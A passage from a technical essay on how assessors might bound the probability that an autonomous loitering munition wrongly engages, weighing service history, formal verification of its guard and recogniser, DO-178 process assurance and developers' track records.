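In the five-condition model, 500 miles without an accident made the assessor less confident. The assessor had expected the riskiest condition to account for 10% of the miles, but the cars drove about a quarter of their miles in it, which raised its expected share of future driving to 23%. The clean record lowered the estimated accident rate in every condition, but not by enough to offset the larger expected share of driving in the riskiest one. Popov's figures imply that the expected overall rate rose from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per thousand miles. If the assessor had kept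 the original mix of conditions, the rate would have fallen to 1.95.

The pessimism therefore depends on treating past miles as evidence about future conditions. This is reasonable for cars that customers drive as they please, but less so for a trial in which testers choose difficult roads, or for a munition that may next be used in different terrain. A force could instead take the failure rate in each condition from its records and the mix of conditions from its plans.

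Two of the CBI figures in the table are also too high. They can be reproduced only by placing all of the favourable belief at one accident in 1,000 miles, but Popov's assessor had 41.2% and 82.1% confidence in the weaker bounds of two and three in 1,000. With all three prior statements entered correctly, CBI guarantees about 45% and 86% confidence in those two bounds. Popov's main point still holds, because both figures are well above the 36.1% and 76.3% from the five-condition model.

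Salako and Muhammad reply that CBI guarantees the lowest confidence only among priors that share the same evidence and the same statistical model. Popov's model also uses the record of where each mile was driven, so the guarantee does not cover it. CBI would have been conservative in his example if it had included the driving conditions. Their reply is correct, but an assessor who has only a total count for an older weapon cannot include conditions that nobody recorded.

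Such detail is often missing even for cars. In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (2025), Popov looked for real data to demonstrate his method, but the American, British and German accident databases he examined did not seem detailed enough. He also warns that a safety claim can be true for a fleet on average but false for the vehicles that spend most of their time in difficult conditions. Likewise, a munition could meet its claim across an army but fail it in the brigade fighting in a city.

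### Why a learned recogniser benefits least

For the example munition, the argument from service history fails at the third premise, because the older weapon did not choose its targets with the new recogniser. It may have homed in on radio signals, compared radar returns with stored patterns, or relied on a person to pick the target. Its record shows how often that method led the weapon to attack the wrong thing. If an anti-radiation missile has never struck a civilian transmitter, that is no evidence about whether a neural network can tell a bus from a troop carrier in a camera image. Evidence from the developer's other products, or from earlier versions of the same recogniser, needs separate arguments.

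The fourth premise would be hard to justify even for a recogniser with its own service record, because a recogniser's error rate can change with the terrain, weather and camera. In a 2019 benchmark by Claudio Michaelis and colleagues, the performance of standard object detectors fell to as little as 30% to 60% of its original level when they added effects such as snow, fog and blur to the images. In the same year, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet, a widely used image collection, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. Newer models may lose less accuracy, and neither study measured wrongful engagements, so an assessor would have to measure the effect for the specific recogniser.

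A fairly small change in conditions can invalidate the claim that the munition's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no more than one in a thousand. Suppose the recogniser proposes a wrongful attack on one decision in 2,000 in clear air and on one in 50 in smoke. If smoke affects 1% of decisions, the overall pfd is about 0.7 in a thousand, and the claim holds. If smoke affects 10%, the pfd is about 2.5 in a thousand. The claim holds only if smoke affects no more than about 2.6% of decisions, and it is hard to see how anyone could promise that in advance on a battlefield.

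Enemies also influence which situations occur. If they discover that a certain decoy, or a certain way of parking next to civilian vehicles, confuses the recogniser, they can make that situation common. Roads and weather do not adapt to a car's weaknesses. A clean record against an enemy who had not yet studied the munition could therefore become obsolete quickly, even if the software, terrain and climate stayed the same.

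### What still carries over

The argument works much better for the reused fuze. A force can count launches from its stock records, and people nearby are likely to notice a warhead that explodes too early. If the older weapon was launched 20,000 times without a premature explosion, the record supports an upper bound of about one premature explosion per 6,700 launches, at 95% confidence. The assessor still has to check that the new munition subjects the fuze to similar shocks and temperatures, and that the fuzes in stock have not deteriorated with age.

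A reused airframe's service record can support a claim about how often the munition crashes before reaching its search area. A reused datalink's record can show how often orders to cancel an attack reached the weapon, but only under the level of jamming it encountered. Such an order can prevent a wrongful engagement only if an operator recognises the mistake in time.

Service history could also support confidence in the guard if the manufacturer reuses the navigation unit. The geofence check depends on the position error staying within a limit, and old flight records may show how often the unit exceeded it. If the error stayed within the limit on all of 2,995 comparable flights, the assessor can be 95% confident that it exceeds the limit on at most one flight in a thousand. This bound, too, no longer holds if the enemy starts to jam or falsify satellite signals.

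The service history of reused parts does not shorten the recogniser's trial. If the record shows that those parts cause at most one wrongful engagement in 10,000 decisions, the remaining parts may cause at most nine in 10,000 for the whole munition to stay within a limit of one in 1,000. If the assessor tests the remaining parts in a simulator that leaves out the reused hardware, the classical requirement rises from 2,995 failure-free demands to 3,328.

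## Formal verification of components

The example munition's guard has no service history, but its developers can still offer strong evidence about it before its first flight by using formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program does what its specification requires. For a geofence check that reads two 32-bit coordinates, such a proof covers all of the about 18 billion billion positions the check could receive, whereas a trial of 2,995 demands samples almost none of them.

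### What a proof establishes

Such a proof shows that the model of the program satisfies the specification for every input that satisfies the assumptions. For the guard, the theorem might be that, for every reported position and every search area with at most 64 corners, the guard permits an engagement only if the reported position lies inside the area.

That theorem concerns the reported position, which may differ from the true one. It doesn't cover a search area with 65 corners. A guard that blocked every engagement would satisfy it. And if the model describes the source code, the theorem doesn't cover faults that the compiler introduces.

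The "trusted computing base" of a verified system is everything that must be correct for the theorem to hold when the system runs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) include the specification, the verification tools, and the libraries, operating system and hardware that the system relies on.

Suppliers sometimes claim more than they have proved. For example, the Ethereum Foundation examined an announcement about SP1, a program that certifies the results of other programs. The announcement used the word "correctness", but the teams behind it had proved only that SP1 cannot certify a wrong result (soundness), and only for certain instructions. They had also assumed that their translation of the official processor specification was accurate. An assessor should therefore ask for the theorem and its assumptions.

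### From a proof to a probability

Conservative Bayesian inference requires a probability, which a theorem does not supply. Rushby connects the two through the probability of perfection. Perfect software never fails, so the chance of failure on a random demand cannot exceed the chance that the software is imperfect. The assessor then has to judge how likely the guard is to be imperfect despite its proof.

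Rushby considers misunderstood requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, but he leaves them out of his calculation because the software he has in mind is a small monitor. Its requirements come straight from the safety case, so an error in them would cast doubt on the whole system. Contradictory specifications would let anyone prove anything, but engineers can rule them out by constructing an example that satisfies the specification, so he leaves these out too, and three hazards remain.

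| Remaining hazard | Suggested doubt | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statements don't mean what people intended | 1 in 10,000 | Try to prove things that ought to follow, and run the specification on examples |
| The analysis left something out, such as the compiler | 1 in 10,000 | Test the finished program on its real hardware |
| The tool accepted a false proof | 1 in 100,000 | Use a very small checker, or several different ones |

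Rushby expects wrong formalisation to be the largest concern. Researchers ran automated checks on specifications written in Z, a formal notation, that had never been checked by machine, and found flaws in most of them. For the geofence, a reviewer could try to prove that the centre of a square search area counts as inside, and that shifting the whole map by a kilometre does not change any decision. If either proof failed, the specification would be wrong.

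The three doubts add up to 2.1 in 10,000, which gives a probability of perfection of 99.979%. But little data supports these figures. Rushby orders the hazards from "personal experience" and writes that he cannot suggest specific contributions. The numbers in his conclusion are an illustration, and they start from a target. If one channel of a two-channel system has a pfd of one in 10,000, a balanced design calls for a similar doubt about the verified channel. He then argues that an assessor could plausibly reach such figures after very careful work.

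He offers two observations in support. Other people found flaws in some of his specifications, but none of the flaws invalidated his theorems. And as far as he knew, no false theorem had ever passed a major verification tool and entered wider use. A reference class would need to be far larger. To support a doubt of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, an assessor would need about 30,000 comparable verified programs, none of them found to be faulty.

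For a weapon, the assessor also has to account for possible errors in the requirements. If there is a 5% chance that the requirement is wrong, for example because the crew's map of the search area fails to exclude something it should, the guard's probability of perfection is at most 95%, however good the proof.

### Where verified software has failed

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified distributed systems, which keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16. None were in the verified protocols, although they searched specifically for protocol bugs, which are common in mature unverified systems.

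Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and disk. One server relied on a single call to the operating system returning a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. Another was written for a reliable network, so a duplicated message could replace a new value with an old one. Two more bugs were in specifications, and three were in the auxiliary tools around the verifier. Two of the tool bugs could cause an incorrect program to pass as verified.

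All three systems had at least one bug in the shim layer or the specification. If the chance of such a bug were two in 10,000 per system, the probability of finding one in all three would be about eight in a trillion. A proof alone is therefore not enough to justify Rushby's figures. This doesn't refute him, because the systems were research prototypes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines, and he was writing about small monitors that people had challenged thoroughly. The bugs also suggest that an assessor should look at the connecting parts. The faulty ones typically ran to only a few hundred lines, and a testing toolkit that the researchers built for them detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

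CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program does. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. They found faults in CompCert in parts that the proof did not cover, and one in its formal model of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. They then tested a newer version for about six years of processor time without finding a case in which it produced wrong code.

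More recent cases also involve the software around a proof. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes feeding a huge number of odd inputs to a verified version of zlib, a compression library. This exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof, and the verified program depended on that runtime. Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified cryptography. The two companies are in open dispute, and we can't calculate a failure rate from a list of bugs without knowing how many programs were examined. Still, an assessor can't treat a product's "verified" label as evidence of perfection.

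### What AI has changed

Verification used to take a great deal of work. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

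AI now writes many of these proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that proofs suit language models because a small, trusted checker rejects any invalid proof, so the model can try again after a mistake. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs there that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the proofs' total length as 180 million lines.

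The properties were narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they concern 239 small test programs, each calling some of a library's functions. For every input below 64 megabytes, in a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). These guarantees are valuable against hackers, but they don't show that a library returns the right answer, except where an assertion checks it. For example, such a proof could succeed for a geofence check that always returned "inside".

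The difference matters for the prior. Suppose that, before any proof, an assessor gives the guard a 60% chance of being perfect. The other 40% consists of a 15% chance that it can crash or corrupt memory, a 20% chance that its logic departs from the specification, and a 5% chance that only the specification is wrong. The claim, with 95% confidence, is that the guard permits at most one in a thousand of the proposals it should block.

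| Proof about the guard | Probability of perfection | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 2,538 |
| No crash or memory error | 71% | 2,068 |
| Code matches its full specification | 92% | 460 |

The last row assumes that the full proof also excludes crashes, and ignores Rushby's small doubts about tools and gaps. As in Littlewood and Wright's example, a successful proof raises the probability that the specification is wrong, here from 5% to 7.7%. Another proof against the same specification would not lower that probability.

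AI can help close some of the gaps on Rushby's list. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof about a program's finished machine code for ordinary PC processors, so the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs. But Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. If the same AI model writes both the guard's code and its specification, one misunderstanding can enter both, and the proof will still succeed.

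Cost was probably never the main obstacle to verifying the guard. At seL4's rate of about 435 lines per person-year, a 200-line guard would take roughly half a person-year, which a weapons programme can afford. Lowering the cost matters more for the thousands of lines of code around it.

### No specification for a military vehicle

A specification for the target recogniser would have to define whether each possible grid of pixel values shows a permitted target, and developers train a network because nobody can write such a definition. Combatants are even harder to define, because their legal status depends partly on what they are doing, and a single frame may not distinguish a fighter who is surrendering from one who is about to throw something. A collection of labelled images is not a complete specification, because it gives the right answer only for the images it contains.

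Formal verification can work well on a neural network whose inputs have a clear meaning. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each receives five numbers describing the positions and motion of the two aircraft, so engineers can state requirements in terms of distance, angle and speed. Checking these requirements originally took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 cases within a limit of about two minutes per case. A munition that used a small network to choose its dive angle could benefit from the same approach.

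For image networks, verifiers mostly prove a weaker property called local robustness. Let x₀ be an image that the network f assigns to class c. The verifier tries to prove that

f assigns class c to every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ δ for every colour value i.

With δ = 2/255, each red, green or blue value may change by at most two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The leading tools calculate the range of values each part of the network can produce across all images within this limit. If the lowest possible score for class c exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the tools split the problem into smaller cases and repeat the calculation until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

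| Network in the 2026 competition | Property | Best tool's result |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Written safety requirements | 139 proved, 47 disproved, of 186 |
| VGGNet16, 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | Same label after small changes to between one and all of the input values | 18 proved, of 18 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector, 52 × 52 pixel images | At least one detection of the same object remains | 66 proved, of 72 |
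| Traffic sign recognisers, up to 1.8 million parameters | Same label after small changes to all pixels | 0 proved, 36 disproved, of 45 |

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, designed in 2014. One of the traffic sign recognisers was 96% accurate on German signs, so high accuracy does not imply robustness. The YOLO result is the closest to a munition's task, but it concerns the wrong error for this purpose. It shows that the detector doesn't lose an object after small changes to the image, which helps prevent a failure to engage, but the detector could still report a tank where there is a bus.

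The tools are less trustworthy than the small proof checkers that Rushby had in mind. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error in more than 3,000 cases. The runner-up, which its developers call "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code, made none. Many verifiers also treat arithmetic as exact, but processors round numbers, so a result very close to the boundary can change with the hardware. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want every tool to produce a proof that others can check.

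### Why stable output does not bound wrongful engagement

A proof of local robustness shows that a recogniser's output stays the same for all images close to a given one, but not that the output is correct. For example, a verifier could prove that a recogniser classifies every image close to a certain photograph of a bus as a troop carrier.

Suppose engineers use only images with correct labels, and combine all the regions in which a verifier has proved the output safe. Let v be the chance that an image from real use falls inside one of them. The recogniser might fail on every image outside, so the proofs guarantee only that

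pfd ≤ 1 − v.

To support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one in a thousand, the verified regions would have to contain 99.9% of the images the munition will encounter. In practice this proportion, v, is likely to be close to zero. One benchmark in the competition tests whether a network gives the same answer when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A munition flying at 30 metres per second covers that distance in a third of a microsecond, so two successive frames of the same bus would rarely lie in the same region.

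Even if v, the probability that an operational image falls inside a verified region, were high, an assessor would have to demonstrate it by drawing images from the operational profile and checking each one. Showing with 95% confidence that v is at least 99.9% would require 2,995 images, all of them inside a verified region. With the same images and correct labels, the assessor could test the recogniser directly, so the proofs do not reduce the number of test images needed.

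Formal proofs make each test stronger. If a recogniser makes no wrongful proposals on 2,995 representative scenes, we can be 95% confident that its rate of wrongful proposals is below one in a thousand. If a verifier also proves that small pixel changes to those scenes cannot cause a wrongful proposal, the same bound holds against an enemy who can make only such changes. The proof does not cover the paint, netting and decoys that real enemies use, because these alter many pixels by large amounts.

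Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained specifically for provable robustness. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, one of them labels 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, but a verifier can prove robustness to changes of δ = 2/255 for only 66.0% of images. For a network trained to resist changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks can exceed 99% accuracy on the same collection. These percentages reflect every kind of error, not just dangerous ones. Still, a munition's developers could easily choose a recogniser because it is easier to verify, even though it causes more attacks on buses.

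Some researchers try to supply the missing specification with a second network that generates images. In one benchmark, a generator draws a road scene from the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier checks whether another network's estimate of the distance stays close to the true value. The best tools proved this in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. The property is meaningful, and a proof covers every scene the generator can draw within the chosen range. But four numbers can't describe all the smoke, rubble and refugees in a war, so an assessor would still need evidence that the generator covers the scenes the munition will encounter. Rushby's hazard of wrong formalisation therefore applies here too, and its probability is far higher than one in 10,000.

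### Proofs around the network

Verification is most useful for the code that surrounds the recogniser. That code copies images from the camera, converts an object's position in the image into map coordinates, passes proposals to the guard, enforces the time limit and sends the command to attack. A fault in any of these steps could cause a wrongful engagement even if the recogniser classified every object correctly. For example, the munition might combine the label from one frame with the coordinates from another and dive on a car next to the tank. Engineers can specify that the munition must attack only an object that the recogniser proposed and the guard permitted, at the coordinates computed from the same frame. They can state this requirement without describing what a tank looks like.

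To connect such proofs with the recogniser, engineers can write a contract that states what the rest of the system needs from perception. For the munition, the contract could be that whenever the recogniser proposes an engagement inside the search area, the object is a permitted target. No verifier can prove this, because it refers to the object itself, but testers can check it by inspecting the object. The engineers then prove that the munition makes no wrongful engagement on any demand where the contract holds. If that proof is sound, the munition's pfd is at most the rate at which the recogniser breaks the contract.

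The contract also allows harmless errors. The recogniser may confuse tanks with troop carriers when both are permitted targets, and it may overlook either. Suppose it mislabels 3% of objects, but only one in 50 of those errors labels a forbidden object inside the search area as a permitted target. It then breaks the contract on 0.6 in every thousand demands, which is within the munition's limit.

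If an assessor tests the recogniser separately, 95% confidence in the whole munition requires confidence in the recogniser of 95% plus the remaining doubt about the surrounding code. The table assumes a 50% chance, before testing, that the recogniser breaks the contract on at most one demand in 10,000.

| Doubt about the surrounding code | Confidence needed in the recogniser | Failure-free demands |
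|---|---|---|
| 0.021%, Rushby's total | 95.021% | 3,275 |
| 1% | 96% | 3,530 |
| 2% | 97% | 3,861 |
| 4% | 99% | 5,103 |
| 5% | 100% | Impossible |

Reducing this doubt from 4% to 1% saves 1,573 demands, and reducing it further to Rushby's figure of one in 10,000 saves only 255 more. A careful proof, combined with tests of the code where verified and unverified parts meet, could therefore provide most of the benefit without anyone having to defend Rushby's figure. The proof also covers every output the recogniser could produce, so it remains valid when developers retrain the recogniser, although the measured rate of broken contracts applies only to the version they tested.

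## Development process assurance and developers' track records

Most developers show that they followed an approved process rather than proving their code correct. They write requirements, have other people review them, trace each requirement to the code, test the code against it and keep records for an outside inspector. The manufacturer of the example munition might present a certificate that it built the guard to the standard used for airliner software, and ask the assessor to assign a high θ on that basis.

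### How standards grade rigour

The aviation guidance DO-178 grades software by the worst harm its failure could cause. Each level has a list of objectives, such as checking that the software's requirements match those of the aircraft system, and people independent of the development team must carry out some of them. The 1992 version, DO-178B, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft to E for software whose failure would have no effect on it. Aviation regulators separately specify how rare each kind of failure should be.

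| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178B | Tolerable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing | 66 | 1 in a billion |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin | 65 | 1 in 10 million |
| C | Major | 57 | 1 in 100,000 |

(The current version, DO-178C, has 71, 69 and 62 objectives at these levels.)

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains where the strictest rate comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, and regulators expect none of these 100 failures in the life of the fleet, each failure can occur at most about once in a billion hours. Modern fleets are much larger and fly more, but regulators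 have kept the figure.

IEC 61508, the industrial standard, assigns a range of failure probabilities to each of its four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts on demand, level 1 covers a probability of failure on demand (pfd) between one in 10 and one in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 covers one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. The munition's limit of one in a thousand lies on the border between levels 2 and 3. Engineers can calculate how often hardware fails at random and compare the result with the range. For software, they mostly apply techniques that the standard recommends for the level, but they cannot work out from this how often the finished program will fail.

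### From objectives to failure rates

Going from Level C to Level B adds eight objectives, and the tolerable failure rate falls by a factor of 100. Going from B to A adds only one more, and the rate falls by another factor of 100. Rushby finds the last step particularly hard to explain because it mainly adds a stricter rule about which tests the developers must run.

Suppose the munition's guard permits an attack only if the object is inside the search area and the time limit has not expired. At Level B, the tests must produce both outcomes of the decision, so one permitted attack and one blocked attack are enough. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the decision by itself, which takes a third test. If a fault keeps the time limit from ever expiring, the guard could pass the first two tests but would fail the third. Rushby adds that the stricter rule has the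 less obvious benefits of forcing developers to write detailed requirements and exposing code that no requirement calls for. But nobody can derive a factor of 100 from these benefits, since the tests do not sample situations in proportion to how often they occur in flight.

Suppose the extra objectives work as filters that stop faulty programs, and a faulty program that gets through fails equally often at every level. The eight objectives added at Level B would then have to stop 99 of every 100 faulty programs that met the objectives of Level C, and the stricter testing at Level A would have to stop 99 of every 100 that remained.

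Defenders of DO-178 can answer that the rates were never meant for software. They apply to aircraft functions, and the guidance rejects attempts to predict how often software will fail. On this view, the levels only direct the most effort to the software that could do the most harm. This is a fair account of the guidance, but it doesn't help someone who has to add up the risks of a whole aircraft or weapon, because leaving software out of the sum amounts to giving it a failure rate of zero.

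Rushby adopts an answer that Bertolino and Strigini, and also Littlewood, had put forward earlier: more assurance raises the probability that the software is perfect. He writes the chance of failure as

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect).

Nuclear regulators assume that the software has faults, so they set the probability of imperfection to 1 and require enough random testing to show that the probability of failure is below one in a thousand. If they accepted that good development practice brings the probability of imperfection below one in ten, testing would only have to show that imperfect software fails less than one time in 100. Aircraft certification instead assumes that imperfect software will fail, so the estimated probability of failure depends only on the probability of imperfection.

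Taken at face value, a failure rate of one in a billion would then require a similarly small probability of imperfection. Rushby doubts that Level A achieves this, because software contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several other incidents on aircraft whose software had run for far less than a billion hours. He therefore suggests an overall failure rate of about one in ten million hours, or worse. If the heavy testing of complete aircraft keeps the second factor below one in a thousand, the probability of imperfection under Level A may be about one in 10,000. Rushby acknowledges that this estimate is rough and mixes rates per hour with probabilities per demand. If it applied to the munition's guard, it would still justify a θ of 99.99%, so the assessor needs to know whether evidence from airliners applies to weapons.

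### The record of airliner software

Daniels wrote in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) that no hull loss in passenger service had been attributed to software failure, although more than 22,000 certified jets were in service. Rushby offers several reasons for this record besides the DO-178B guidance. Investigators study every accident and publish what they find, and the lessons go into later standards. Passenger aircraft resemble one another and change slowly. A small number of experienced companies build their systems, and Boeing and Airbus have traditionally supervised these suppliers closely. Software has also prevented crashes. A system that warns pilots of approaching terrain has largely ended a type of accident that once caused half of all aviation deaths.

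According to Rushby, essentially all of the failures that did occur came from wrong requirements, and none came from programming errors. This also suggests that the DO-178B guidance is very effective at its main purpose, which is making code match its requirements.

DO-178's record has become harder to defend since Daniels wrote. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The software broadly did what its designers had specified, so a defender of DO-178 can attribute the crashes to the system's design rather than the code. Someone assessing a weapon cannot make that distinction, because a wrongful attack is a failure whether the mistake was in the code or in the requirement.

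Even a perfect record would not show that the failure rate is as low as one in a billion flight hours, the rate allowed for a single catastrophic failure condition. Rushby and colleagues put the number of Airbus A320 series flights at 62 million. If none of those flights had a catastrophic software failure, we could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 21 million flights. At about two hours per flight, that bound is roughly 24 times the allowed rate.

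It is also unclear how much the guidance contributed to this record. Daniels found no public data on the defect rate of Level A software or on differences between the levels. He cites a 2003 article by Andy German, who analysed the software of the C-130J military transport aircraft and reported no significant difference in anomaly rates between Levels A and B. The programming language seemed to matter more. Code in C had consistently high anomaly rates, while the best language, SPARK, had one anomaly per 250 lines. An anomaly in the code may never cause a failure, so this is weak evidence against a benefit from Level A, but it gives no support for a factor of 100 between the levels. Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D and another would take it to Levels C, B and A in turn, counting the defects found at each stage.

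In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway argue that a good safety record does not show that a standard works, because careful developers may follow the standard but build safe systems for other reasons. Several participants in a workshop they organised thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software even if the standards disappeared. Assessors also differ in how strictly they apply standards, and a standard that worked for older, simpler systems may work less well for more autonomous ones.

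A weapons developer would lack most of the conditions that Rushby credits for the airliner safety record. Armies seldom publish investigations of their failures, and loitering munitions change much faster than airliners. When a sensor unit failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally, but a munition that has started its dive has no pilot to take over. Rushby also notes that unmanned military aircraft are not certified to passenger standards and have a poor safety record. The certificate for the munition's guard is good evidence that the code matches its requirements, but much weaker evidence that the requirements are right.

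### What a process prior is worth

Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, argue that the techniques in a standard may be useful or even necessary for a given level of reliability, but are not sufficient for it. They make the same criticism of the Capability Maturity Model, which grades software companies by how disciplined their work is. They knew of no evidence that companies with higher grades produce more reliable software. In their view, a company could use its process as evidence only after measuring how reliable its products turned out to be. They knew of only two organisations that claimed to have such a process, an IBM unit in Houston and Hitachi in Japan.

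Two invented prior distributions illustrate the value of knowing that a program came from a good development process. The program's probability of failure on demand must be at most one in 10,000. A program from a "mediocre" process has a 21% chance of missing this requirement before testing and a 5% chance after 10,000 failure-free tests. For an "improved" process, the figures are 5% and 1%. In this example, knowing that the process is good reduces the risk as much as 10,000 failure-free tests do.

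Whether the munition needs a trial would depend on whether the assessor considers its development process mediocre or improved. If a mediocre process gives 79% confidence that the pfd is at most one in 10,000, conservative Bayesian inference requires 1,799 failure-free demands to support a claim of one in a thousand, whereas the 95% confidence given by an improved process removes the need for any. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the trial by persuading the assessor that its process is improved, so the assessor should ask for a count of earlier products and what happened to them.

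### Three flawless products

Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence for the Quantitative Assessment*, work out what such a count can support. Their model treats a company's similar products as a family, and each product's probability of failure on demand (pfd) as a random draw from the family's distribution. The assessor doesn't know this distribution but learns about it from the products the company has already built.

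In their example, three earlier products have each met ten million demands without a failure. The table gives the chance that a fourth product will handle ten million demands without a failure, or another ten million if it has already done so for that many.

| Starting belief about the family | No evidence | Three earlier products | The product's own record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very vague | 6.2% | 75.0% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
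| Average pfd at most 1 in 1,000 | 18.2% | 75.5% | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| Average pfd at most 1 in 100,000 | 96.9% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With the vague starting belief, the new product still has a 25% chance of failing after thirty million failure-free demands on other products, but only about a 4% chance after ten million failure-free demands of its own. The last row shows much higher confidence, but nearly all of it was already in the starting belief.

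A short calculation shows where the 75% comes from. Littlewood and Wright describe the family by a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and one of its parameters, a, is close to zero when nearly all the products are extremely reliable. The chance that a randomly chosen product survives a large number n of demands is then roughly n^(−a). If the assessor starts by treating all values of a from 0 to 1 alike, and m earlier products have each survived n demands, the chance that the next one does so is about

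∫ n^(−(m+1)a) da / ∫ n^(−ma) da ≈ m / (m + 1).

With three earlier products this is 3/4. Because n cancels out, a billion demands on each product would give the same answer as ten million. Littlewood and Wright suspected from their numerical results that such a limit exists. Under this prior, a company needs nine flawless products for a 90% chance that the next will match them, and nineteen for a 95% chance.

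The number of products matters so much because each product, however long it runs, is only one sample from the family. Ten million demands without a failure are strong evidence that a particular product was good, but they give little information about how many bad ones the company makes, and the new product may be one of those. A product's own record is stronger evidence about its future reliability, because if its pfd were high enough to make a failure likely in the next ten million demands, it would probably have failed in the first ten million.

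Littlewood and Wright see some value in the record of earlier products. Adding it to the new product's own record lowers the estimated chance of a failure in the next ten million demands from 4% to 1%, and the evidence costs the company almost nothing to collect.

For the munition, suppose the manufacturer's three earlier guards had records like these and, for the moment, that only the guard can fail. A guard with a pfd above one in 100,000 would almost never survive ten million demands, so a 75% chance that the new guard would survive them implies at least 75% confidence that its pfd is one in 100,000 or lower. The conservative method then requires 1,864 failure-free demands, compared with 2,995 in the classical trial. Thirty million demands on the older guards therefore reduce the number required for the new one by about 1,130.

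Few weapons will have records that long. If the three older guards had made only 3,000 decisions each, the new one would still have about a 75% chance of making 3,000 without a failure. But a guard with a pfd of one in 10,000 has a 74% chance of doing the same. The record would therefore guarantee less than 5% confidence that the new guard's pfd is at most one in 10,000. Longer records allow a stronger claim about the pfd, and more products allow more confidence in that claim.

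### The share of perfect products

A similar model can support a claim about the probability that a system is perfect. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) apply the worst-case method to the assessor's beliefs about what share of a process's products are perfect.

In the simplest version, every imperfect product has the same known probability of failure on demand, here one in a thousand. The assessor starts with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the products are perfect and 90% confidence that at least 99% are. Several earlier products then run without failure.

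| Earlier products | Failure-free demands on each | Remaining doubt that at least 90% are perfect |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.05% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.05% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

If an imperfect product has a pfd of one in a thousand, extending the records of ten products from 10,000 demands each to a million barely reduces the doubt, because such a product would almost certainly have failed within the first 10,000. Increasing the number of products from ten to fifty cuts the doubt more than fortyfold. Longer records help more when faults are harder to find. If an imperfect product has a pfd of one in a million, the same extension for ten products reduces the doubt from almost 5% to 2.9%.

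The assessor in this example starts out 90% sure that at least 99% of the company's products are perfect, which means accepting most of the company's case before looking at any of its products.

In a more realistic version, the pfds of imperfect products can vary in any way, so the assessor must also judge R, the chance that a randomly chosen product is imperfect but still passes its n demands. If the assessor can state only one belief about the share of perfect products and one about R, flawless records increase the doubt, in one example from 5% to 5.7% after ten flawless products. The records rule out processes that produce unreliable software, but under the worst prior, the process that best explains them makes slightly too few perfect products, and the products that make up the shortfall are imperfect but very reliable.

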